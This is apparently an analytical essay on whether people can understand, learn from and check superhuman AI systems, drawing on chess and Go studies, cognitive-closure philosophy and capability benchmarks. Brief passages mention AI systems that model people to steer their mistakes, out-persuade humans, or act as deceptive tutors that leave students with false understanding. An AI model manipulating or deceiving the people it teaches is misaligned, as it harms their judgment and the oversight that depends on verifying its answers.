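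The excerpt then estimates AlphaZero's strength if it started without its queen. A pawn is worth about 200 rating points, so losing the queen should cut AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should win easily. More recent results suggest that this estimate was too low, at least for programs built to play with such a handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a person now needs nearly the strength of an International Master, a title that normally requires a rating of 2400, to break even in fast games against a Leela program without its queen.

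AlphaZero might have done as badly as predicted, because it trained only against itself and so chose moves suited to strong replies. The Leela programs are better at steering people toward mistakes. People also seem to cope better in slow games. But a program that predicts people's mistakes can apparently overcome a handicap that looked decisive. This gives some support to Horvitz and West's concern about AI systems that model people.

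The claim that AlphaZero's moves are comprehensible bears more directly on the second premise, because it suggests that a system can be far ahead of people without being ahead in quality. But the excerpt counts a move as comprehensible if an expert can list its advantages and disadvantages, even if the expert can't say why AlphaZero preferred it to another. One reply to the excerpt argues that chess may also be a misleading example. Noughts and crosses leaves no room for surprising strategies, chess leaves some, and Go leaves more. If superhuman play looks stranger as games get richer, superhuman engineering or politics might look even stranger. Three games are a weak basis for extrapolation, though a better one than chess alone.

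The excerpt's author also concedes that they would bet on AlphaZero to win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won one. If that bet is right, a community cannot always close a gap that is too wide for its individual members.

### Will other tasks turn out like chess?

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human limitations are seldom as severe as they are in chess, so they expect AI to outperform people by a wide margin in relatively few real-world tasks. For example, they think trained people are already close to the ceiling at forecasting events such as elections and at persuading people to act against their own interests. In terms of the three-phase curve, their view implies that g2 is often only a little above human level.

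A newer preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This suggests that trained people were further from the upper limit on persuasion than Narayanan and Kapoor's essay implies. It doesn't refute their prediction as worded, because people who give to charity are not necessarily acting against their own interests.

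Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with unaided people, because human abilities have always depended on technology. This is a fair point about what people can achieve. A surgeon with a scanner knows more about a patient's heart than one without. But the point is less reassuring about dependence, because people who can keep up with AI only by using other AI still depend on AI.

### Is the gap widening?

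AI systems are improving quickly by the usual measures. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rises from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167, so the rise since GPT-5 has continued at much the same pace, about 16 points a year.

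METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success.

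In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The trend may well have continued since then, but METR can't confirm that with those tasks.

Neither measure shows how far AI is from human understanding. A higher score on Epoch's index means a model does better on tests that people or their computers can mark. It doesn't show whether anyone could follow how the model reached its answers, and no particular score marks the point where people would no longer be able to follow.

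METR's measure has a different problem, because it rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A 16-hour task takes such a person two working days. If the time horizon reached forty years, an AI could do a whole career's work on its own, but a person could also have done that work. A task that no person could ever finish can't be placed on the scale. The time horizon therefore measures speed and persistence more than quality. A phone does more arithmetic in a second than a person could do in a lifetime, but that doesn't make its answers harder to understand. A system might also reach an idea in a few seconds that people could never grasp, and the time horizon would not capture this.

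## Are there ideas that no human could understand?

Philosophers debated whether some ideas are beyond human understanding long before anyone worried about superhuman AI. They call a mind "cognitively closed" to an idea if the mind's basic make-up prevents it from ever grasping that idea. People are not cognitively closed to a subject merely because they haven't studied it or lack data about it, as everyone lacks data about regions of space too distant for their light to have reached us.

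### The case for closure

*Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) gives the standard definition of cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever lead it to grasp that property or understand that theory. Closure is usually relative to a type of mind. For example, armadillos can't do elementary arithmetic, but humans can. McGinn sees minds, like bodies, as biological products with particular strengths and weaknesses, so he thinks it would be strange if there were nothing humans couldn't understand.

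He builds on two earlier thinkers. The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, and "mysteries", which they are not. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues for "epistemic boundedness", the view that minds like ours are unable to think some thoughts. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) point out in *The end of science?* that Fodor's argument doesn't depend on evolution. Fodor thinks any finite mind has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent. If he is right, AI systems have blind spots too, though not necessarily the same ones as people.

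The comparison with animals shows at most that human closure is possible. McGinn also offers an actual example, the question of how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, P, explains it, and considers how people might discover P. Introspection shows them their experiences, but not how these depend on the brain. Looking at the brain shows them cells and activity laid out in space, and he thinks nothing spatial could ever make the link understandable. Scientists can also infer things they cannot see, but he argues that they do this by extending what they observe, as they did when they arrived at molecules by imagining very small objects. They need only more physical properties to explain physical observations of the brain, so he concludes that these inferences will never lead them to P.

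On this view, greater intelligence would not be enough to understand consciousness. McGinn says that descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still fail if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection, as we do. A system that reasoned like a person, only better, might therefore find consciousness as baffling as we do. A less capable system might understand it if it formed concepts differently.

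In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, Dennett (1991) agrees that some phenomena could in principle be forever beyond human understanding, but finds McGinn's argument about consciousness embarrassing. He also rejects the comparison with animals, because a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, whereas people do understand the question about consciousness. He asks for an example of a real creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer. McGinn's paper describes an imaginary one, whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It might see ice melt and wonder why, but it could never think of atoms.

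Dennett also notes that Chomsky and Fodor celebrate people's ability to understand infinitely many sentences, and asks why these would not include the sentences that state the solutions. This argument seems too quick, because most English speakers can parse "every Hilbert space has an orthonormal basis" without knowing what it means. They could learn what the words mean, but the two sides disagree about whether people can always learn the words they would need.

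The point about the monkey is less comforting when we apply it to AI. An antibiotic can cure a monkey that will never wonder what bacteria are. Similarly, people might ask an AI system for a drug and get one that works for reasons they could not even ask about.

### Could a person work through anything a computer can?

In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations. The mathematician Alan Turing analyzed this work as looking at a few symbols at a time and writing or erasing symbols according to fixed rules. He argued that a very simple machine could do the same. He also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine of this kind when given a description of it. A person can follow the universal machine's rules too, so people could in principle carry out any computer program by hand, including that of a superhuman AI.

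The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning roughly that they can understand anything that can be explained. In a passage quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he responds to the suggestion that some truths might be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. If we lack only speed and memory, he says, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If another intelligence could understand things that we couldn't understand even with such help, he argues, then the world would not be explicable. He considers that claim equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural.

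Deutsch is right that people can supplement their speed and memory, at least up to a point. But he seems to treat "explicable" as if it meant "explicable to us". McGinn believes that consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation and that a different kind of mind might find it easily. He may be wrong, but his view doesn't invoke the supernatural.

Turing's result doesn't fill this gap, because carrying out a program is different from understanding it. The rules of a universal machine fit on one page. A patient person who learned them could work through a program that adds numbers, another that plays chess and a third that designs drugs, following the same rules each time. If those rules were enough for understanding, anyone who had learned them would already understand drug design.

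The work would also be very slow. A language model with a trillion parameters needs roughly two trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word or part of a word, if it uses all its parameters. At ten seconds per operation, a person would need more than 600,000 years, and would still not know why the model produced that word.

A defender of Deutsch could reply that understanding is presumably also a computation, so a person could carry it out. But it isn't clear that the person would be the one who understands. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Some philosophers think the person and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but hardly anyone thinks the person alone does.

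Deutsch quotes Einstein as saying that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* explains that this differs from executing a program because, although the pencil helped Einstein remember things and catch errors, the important points ended up in his head, where he could reason further with them. This suggests a practical test of understanding: an engineer who understands why a bridge stands can say roughly what would happen if one cable snapped, while someone who has only worked through the engineer's calculation would need another calculation.

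### Pictures, tools and colleagues

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that people who write about closure confuse two things. Representational closure means that people could never produce the true theory of something. Psychological closure means that they could never get an intuitive grasp of the theory, even if they had it. Because either can occur without the other, there are four possibilities:

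| | People can grasp the theory | People cannot grasp the theory |
|---|---|---|
| **They can produce the true theory** | Most of school science | Perhaps quantum mechanics |
| **They cannot produce the true theory** | They feel they understand, but their theory is false | They have neither a true theory nor a grasp of it |

Before Copernicus, astronomers had an excellent grasp of a false theory, in which the sun goes around the earth, though they were capable of understanding the true one. In quantum mechanics, physicists can predict the behavior of particles extremely accurately, but many say they can't make sense of it.

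The tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, shows how people can work with something they can't picture. Boudry and colleagues mention that mathematicians can derive how many edges it has. Moving a square at right angles to its surface makes a cube. The square's four edges appear twice, at the start and at the end, and each of its four corners traces out a new edge, which gives 12. Moving a cube in a fourth direction likewise doubles its 12 edges and adds one for each of its 8 corners, so a tesseract has 32. A teenager can follow this and work out that the five-dimensional version has 80, so by the test above they understand something about tesseracts without being able to visualize one.

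Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn wants to prove representational closure but only describes how confused people feel, which is evidence of psychological closure at most. This is fair to the passages they quote from his later work, but less fair to his 1989 paper, where the argument about how scientists form new concepts is meant to show that people could never arrive at the theory. A different objection to that argument is that physicists' concepts have moved a very long way from anything they observe. Vlerick and Boudry also concede that they haven't ruled out closure, only McGinn's argument for it.

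Boudry and colleagues also distinguish "bare" brains from "scaffolded" ones, which have the help of tools and other people. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can build instruments that detect it. No scientist could model the climate in their head, but scientists can model it with mathematics and computers. Boudry and colleagues also think that a group of scientists can understand what no single member does, as may be true of the 99 authors in Hardwig's example. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that a species adapted to medium-sized, slow-moving objects could never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, although human brains have hardly changed since.

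They compare other animals to adding machines, which can do only one kind of job, and people to general-purpose computers. They expect that any limits people run into would make each step take more effort than the last, but would never force progress to stop. They think the burden of proof is on the pessimists, who would have to show that no combination of tools, including future ones, could bring people closer to an answer.

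That is a very demanding standard, since nobody can survey tools that don't exist yet. It works well against McGinn, who claims that people will never explain consciousness, but less well against someone who says only that they might not. Past successes are encouraging but biased evidence, because we can list the mysteries that people solved but not the ones that never occurred to them.

When the tool is an AI, the reply also becomes less reassuring. Scientists who use a climate model wrote its equations and can say what each one stands for. When physicists divide a problem among themselves, somebody understands each part. If an AI supplies one of the parts, perhaps nobody understands that part. Boudry and colleagues themselves allow that science might one day produce accurate theories that no human can understand. They find this less worrying than having no theory at all. That is reasonable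 for people who want to know about the world, but such a theory could be nearly as bad as none for people who want to be able to do without the AI that supplied it.

### An argument of a billion steps

People may also fail to understand something because it is too long. Suppose an AI system supports a conclusion with an argument of a billion steps, each simple enough for a person to follow in ten seconds. Reading it would take ten billion seconds, or about 317 years without a break. A person who read for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get through about 3% of it in a forty-year career.

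Ten thousand readers could share the work. Each would read 100,000 steps, which would take about 35 eight-hour days. Together they would have followed the whole argument, though each would have seen only a ten-thousandth of it.

The mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups also divided the proof among themselves, but they could summarize their results for each other. One could prove a result in a long article, and the others could use it after reading a single sentence. A good summary would help with the billion-step argument too, since someone could learn the main ideas and leave the details to others. The example is disturbing only if the argument cannot be shortened into a good summary.

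Arguments like that do exist in mathematics, and this follows from the same 1936 paper by Turing that shows people can carry out any program. Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no mechanical method can decide, for every statement in a standard system of logic, whether it has a proof. Suppose a formula could take the length of any provable statement and give a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any given statement has a proof by trying every possible proof up to that limit, which Turing and Church showed to be impossible. So no such formula exists, and some short statements have only proofs that are far too long for anyone to read.

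This doesn't show whether any of those statements are worth knowing. Mathematicians can sometimes shorten a proof drastically by adopting a new axiom, but they then need a reason to believe the axiom.

Length can also be measured in more than one way. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long sequences. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than the sequence. But a short program can take a long time to run. If a computer proves a claim by checking a billion cases, anyone can understand what it did and why that proves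 the claim, but they may still lack a reason why there were no exceptions.

In practice, it is very hard to know that an explanation has no shorter version. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that every consistent set of axioms has a fixed limit, and the axioms can't prove that the Kolmogorov complexity of any particular sequence (the length of its shortest program) is above that limit. If people can't find a simpler explanation of an AI system's discovery, there may be none, or they may not have looked hard enough.

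### A proposed horizon for understanding

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, tries to turn limits like these into a theory of what one mind can understand of another. Li, a researcher at ByteDance, starts from the assumption that any intelligent agent has finite memory, computing power and energy. By a principle of physics due to Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Li then postulates a limit, B, on the complexity of any single step that an agent can take in as one meaningful change. If the agent has power P and the step takes time t, the limit is about:

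B ≈ Pt / (kT ln 2)

An AI with far more power than a brain would have a much higher B. It could grasp in one step a change that people can only watch as an opaque process. In Li's view, people could then check that the AI's strategy succeeded, but could never know why, and would have to memorize its results as rules of thumb. Li's main evidence is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo.

According to the abstract, the paper proves a strict limit, but the body introduces B as a postulate. The formula also gives a figure far too high to explain why people find things hard to understand. A brain uses about 20 watts, and at body temperature the formula allows it roughly 7 × 10^21 bits a second, while people show about 10 bits a second in their behavior. These numbers measure different things, but the gap is so large that heat is unlikely to stop anyone from understanding a strategy. Working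 memory, which holds about four chunks, is a much more likely explanation.

The conclusion then depends on Li's openly stated condition that the AI's strategy is "algorithmically irreducible". If people can break a strategy into steps that are each below their own limit, they can follow it. Li argues that intelligent agents have to build complicated ideas out of simple, reusable parts, which gives some reason to expect that people often could do this. Li also assumes that all intelligent processes are computable in Turing's sense. If so, every strategy already breaks down into tiny steps, and people could fail to understand it only because there are too many steps or because the steps don't add up to anything a person would call a reason. That brings us back to the billion-step argument.

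Li expects useful AI strategies to be like this, claiming that predictions must become harder for a given observer to interpret as they approach the greatest possible accuracy. Astronomy suggests otherwise. *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of an earlier book by Deutsch, points out that nobody could memorize all the observations of the planets, but many astrophysicists understand the planets' motions as fully as anyone does, because one fairly simple theory covers them all. That theory, Einstein's, is also the most accurate one we have. But planets may be unusual, and there may be no equally simple theory of cells or economies. Nobody knows how many of the things people want from AI can be explained this simply, and Li's paper doesn't offer a way to find out.

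### How incomprehensible would AI have to be?

The third step of the argument about AI is that once the gap is wide enough, people can neither learn what a system knows nor check its answers. The part about learning does not require an idea that is closed to every possible mind, since such an idea would be closed to the AI as well. Showing that people are closed to an idea in McGinn's sense would be enough, but it is not necessary. There is no convincing example of such closure, and Boudry and colleagues give good reasons to be wary of declaring one.

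The argument requires only that some ideas be incomprehensible in practice, meaning that people working together, with the tools they would have without the AI, could not understand them in the time they have. Understanding here means more than reading every step. If ten thousand people each followed a different ten-thousandth of an AI's argument, they might be confident of its conclusion. But if circumstances changed and they needed a new conclusion, they would probably have to go back to the AI.

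There are surely truths too long for anyone to understand, but people lose nothing by ignoring most of them. Such truths are a problem only if a system's most useful answers depend on them and no answer that people can understand would work nearly as well. A slightly worse drug that doctors understand, for instance, might be good enough.

This makes the third step easier to defend, but it also makes the critical width much less definite. People could understand more with another decade, a better notation or twice as many researchers. They might also find a shorter explanation of something that had seemed hopeless, as people often have. So they could be stuck for years without knowing whether they had reached the limit. Most number theorists now think Mochizuki's proof is faulty, for example, but the members of Project LANA could not tell whether the step that stopped them was a gap in the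 proof or something they did not yet understand.

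## Can people learn what a superhuman system knows?

Chess and Go are good test cases because programs have been better than any human at both games for years, and the best players have spent much of that time trying to learn from them.

### Finding something to teach

The most direct test used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, divide knowledge into what only people know, what only the machine knows, and what both know. They criticize most attempts to explain AI systems for looking only at what both know. Their example of knowledge only the machine had is a move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

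Human and AI knowledge overlap a lot, at least in chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without any human games. This made it reasonable to hope that people could learn some of what AlphaZero had learned that they didn't already know.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that looks ahead along possible lines of play. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept is a direction in the space of these lists, which means a set of weights, one for each number. To find one, they compared a line of play that the search preferred with one that it rejected, and looked for weights v such that, at every step:

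v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the list of numbers for the preferred line and z⁻ is the list for the rejected one. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. If the preferred line's list were 5, 2 and 1 and the rejected line's were 3, 2 and 4, weights of 1, 0 and 0 would give 5 for the preferred line and 3 for the rejected one, so the first number might track something the plan is meant to increase. Many sets of weights satisfy such conditions, and the researchers preferred sets in which most weights are zero, to leave out irrelevant information. For things a plan is meant to avoid, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

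This method produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters.

The first was whether another AI could learn the concept. For each candidate, they collected "prototypes", positions in which the same weights separated good lines from bad ones. They then took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. A student trained on prototypes improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level that would have taken at least 10,000 rounds of AlphaZero's normal training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

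The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the layer they relied on most, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human positions in 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

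### Teaching four grandmasters

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. The researchers count 36 to 48 puzzles per player, apparently counting the repeated puzzles twice.

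Schut and colleagues give these scores in the version published in 2025, without saying which player is which:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. Overall, the players went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half.

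One grandmaster went from solving 0 out of 4 puzzles to 2 out of 4 on a concept that involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker. In one continuation, White could give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost with the pawn on its original square. In the third phase, the grandmaster found a bishop move that forced an enemy rook onto a passive square before White started play on the other side of the board.

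Another concept involves accepting fewer pieces in return for more space. In the first phase, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan. In the third phase, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's line, White treats the rook as badly placed there and keeps advancing the pawn. The researchers conclude that the grandmaster did not learn this concept. They suggest that learning it may take more examples, or that people are too used to prioritizing other things, such as king safety.

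### How much did they learn?

In this very small test, scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might shift that average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because given their own counts of rises and falls, it can't be much below 0.3 across concepts. The gain is probably still real, but if rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 scores that changed would rise about 5% of the time. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

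It is also unclear what the players learned. After seeing a dozen strange answers, they may just have started looking for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas for a living. They could have tested this explanation by teaching a player one concept and testing them on another, as they did with the AI students.

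An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero rather than playing strength. A player who chose a move nearly as good got no credit. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else. AlphaZero is far stronger than any of the players, so agreeing with it more often is probably an improvement, but nobody tested whether they won more games afterwards.

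The first filter matters most for the argument about AI because the researchers never showed people a concept that the AI student had failed to learn. The study therefore doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The 97.6% figure doesn't show this either, because the discarded candidates included things that chess players already know, and some might have been easier for a person to learn than for a neural network. The study also left out the part of AlphaZero's lead that comes from calculating more than people can, which teaching would not transfer.

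Still, if the result holds up, a superhuman system had some knowledge that the best humans lacked, and they could learn part of it from a few examples. That is some evidence that people can still learn from a system that is far ahead of them.

### What Go players learned

Go offers far more data. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo rated best. If KataGo's move would give a 60% chance of winning and the player's gives 57%, the player's move scores 97 out of 100.

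The scores were fairly flat for 66 years. They began to climb after AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016 and other strong programs appeared over the following year. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move "novel" if it is the first in its game to create a sequence not found in any earlier game in their data. They estimate that after superhuman AI arrived, scores rose by about 0.6 points for ordinary moves and about 1.1 points for novel ones. Novel moves had scored about 0.6 points lower than ordinary ones, and this gap shrank to about 0.1 points.

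Professionals now seem to open the game noticeably better, though they are still nowhere near the programs. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), written by a competitive Go player, argues that the data show a minimal effect on human performance. A gain of 0.6 points is very little for a single move, but a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, and 30 such gains would total about 18 points if they simply added up. They don't add up exactly, and a professional whose opponents have improved just as much won't win more often.

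Shin and colleagues tested whether memorizing the programs' moves explained the players' improvement. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest had still improved. Players also improved on moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games no longer match any earlier sequence. They replied better, too, when their opponent had just departed from KataGo's best line, where a memorized sequence would not have helped. So players learned something they could apply in new positions, which is part of understanding.

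The study compares periods rather than players with and without AI, so something else might have contributed. But it would be quite a coincidence if another cause had ended a 66-year plateau at the same time.

### Better moves, missing reasons

Many professional Go players say they still can't explain the moves they copy from AI. Even top players don't understand all of AI's moves, according to "AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think", a February 2026 MIT Technology Review report quoted in *Article*, a post on a chess programming forum (towforce, 2026). One of them says AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice over 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, which summarizes the same report.

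Korean newspapers report that professional Go players study the "blue spot", the move the program rates most likely to win, and try to work out the reason for it. Segye Ilbo's *Professionals' Study Groups Wither* (March 2026) reports that they can interpret some of these moves, but that many remain hard to understand precisely. An official of the Korea Baduk Association, which runs professional Go in the country, told the paper that players often follow the program's sequence up to a certain stage and then leave it because they can't fully keep up. Fights in the center of the board often start at that point. The point where a player leaves the program's sequence is therefore a rough sign of where their understanding ends.

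Kyunghyang Shinmun's *The Future of Korean Go in the AI Era* (May 2026) interviews Ryu Dong-wan, who trains about thirty young players. He finds AI the quickest way to get the right answer, but fears that children who always use it will stop thinking for themselves and end up solving only problems they have already seen. He wants them to understand why a move works rather than just copy it. One of his students, who is 17 and has studied Go for 14 years, thinks nobody can understand AI completely.

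Chess players have a similar problem. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, reports that masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, using sequences they have checked with a program. Some younger grandmasters exploit this by choosing slightly worse moves that their opponents are unlikely to have prepared for. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu surprised an opponent with a move that programs had long rated as inferior, and won. The opponent's preparation no longer applied, so he had to think for himself. A player who had memorized the moves without learning the reasons for them would be in trouble at that point, because knowing the reasons helps a player find a reply.

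But players may have learned something even if they can't state a reason for it. Experts have always had tacit knowledge, and a Go master before 2016 might also have said only that a move "felt right". When a human master couldn't explain a move, though, a student could ask about alternatives and watch how the master thought about them. Now a student can use a program to see what happens after another move, but it shows only more moves and percentages. One commenter on the LessWrong post *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* argues that the programs' great strength makes them worse partners for reviewing a game.

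### The vocabulary problem

A program that talks may not solve the problem, because people would have to describe its concepts in words they already have, which stand for concepts they already have.

Schut and colleagues faced this problem in their AlphaZero study. They note that any description of a new concept in ordinary language will resemble old concepts, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. They described AlphaZero's concepts anyway, but warn that the descriptions may not capture them fully. They also measured how these concepts relate to ones that people have already labeled. For example, they linked the concept behind the bishop puzzle to gaining space and recapturing pieces. A chess player would find that informative, but wouldn't learn from it where to move the bishop.

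The researchers avoided the problem by using puzzles instead of words. This method relied on the players' exceptional ability to see what several positions have in common, and the researchers say that other people may need to learn in other ways. The method may also be hard to use outside games. A chess puzzle fits on one board and a program can solve it at once, whereas an example of a new concept in medicine might be a patient whose treatment takes years to work.

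Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that people and machines don't yet share. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but precise enough to have a definite meaning. If people could learn such words, they might also help with the limits of working memory, because a complicated idea with a name can become a single chunk. To show that the approach is possible, the researchers taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. These examples are modest because people already understand length and variety, and the learner was the machine. Teaching a person a word for something only the machine understands would be much harder.

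In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest using conversation instead. They imagine a language model that works out what a user knows and misunderstands, and adapts its explanations accordingly. Schut and colleagues suggested a simpler version, in which players could try their own moves against AlphaZero during the lesson to see why it hadn't chosen them.

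A system that could do this would remove one obstacle that Go players face, but it could also mislead its students. Kim and colleagues say that their approach is less suitable when the model might be deceptive. Even an honest tutor can leave a student with a false sense of understanding, and one that models its students very well might do so more easily. Horvitz and West have a similar worry. Students' opinions of a lesson are therefore poor evidence of what they learned. A better test is the one the grandmasters took, which required them to solve new problems without the system's help.

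A system may also be unable to put its own skill into words. A language model can talk, unlike AlphaZero, but even people can't always explain what they know how to do. The physicists who built the first lasers of a new type couldn't write down everything another laboratory needed to know. The reason a model gives for its answer may be plausible without being what produced the answer, but it could still be worth learning if it helps people with the next problem.

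### Improving is not catching up

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against the Go program KataGo and won two. He started each game with two extra stones on the board, a large advantage. *Shingongjineung* (2026), a column in Kyunghyang Shinmun, says few people expected him to win even so. In practice games, few professionals had held out against KataGo with three extra stones. The column credits his success to treating AI as a teacher.

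It is unclear whether the gap between people and programs is growing or shrinking. Segye Ilbo reported in March that it had widened. After the match, Kim Taek-geun wrote in *Rereading Shin Jin-seo's Victory* (2026) that it had clearly narrowed. He thought a human win on equal terms would be hard for now, but predicted that someone would surpass AI before long. Both could be right about the gap so far. People have improved, so they have narrowed the gap with any program that stays the same, such as the AlphaGo of 2016, but they may have fallen further behind the best program available. Handicap games could help settle this if champions played the newest program every few years. If they kept needing the same number of extra stones, they would be keeping pace.

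People can therefore learn a lot from a system without catching up with it. Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, now says the difference between him and Shin Jin-seo, the best human player, is like that between heaven and earth, according to the Korean newspaper Financial News (September 2026). He may be being modest, but if he is even partly right, top human play has improved a great deal in ten years. Shin still needs a head start against KataGo. The chess grandmasters also improved, but they still missed more than half of the puzzles after the lesson.

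Whether people are catching up depends on how fast the systems improve as well as how fast people learn. But people can do without a system they haven't caught up with, as long as they can manage well enough on their own. By that standard, Go players are in a good position. If every Go program disappeared, professionals would probably still play better openings than professionals did in 2015, and they could teach those openings to their students.

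They would lose their main source of new ideas and their most reliable way to judge old ones, though, and some of what they relied on before AI is already gone. Segye Ilbo reports that playing a professional and reviewing the game together used to be considered the best way to study. As AI spread, professionals gradually stopped studying in groups, and Sosohoe, a long-standing research group, lost the basis for its activities.

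## Can people check answers they could not have found themselves?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so people may be able to check a system's answers long after they can no longer learn from it. The best human players have learned only part of the knowledge in chess and Go programs, and people would have to take the rest on trust if they couldn't check it.

In 2020, for example, researchers found the two prime numbers whose product is RSA-250, a 250-digit number that a security company had set as a challenge. The search would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Each prime has 125 digits, so a person could check the product by hand with about 15,600 single-digit multiplications and many additions. This would take perhaps two weeks and require no knowledge of how the researchers found the primes.

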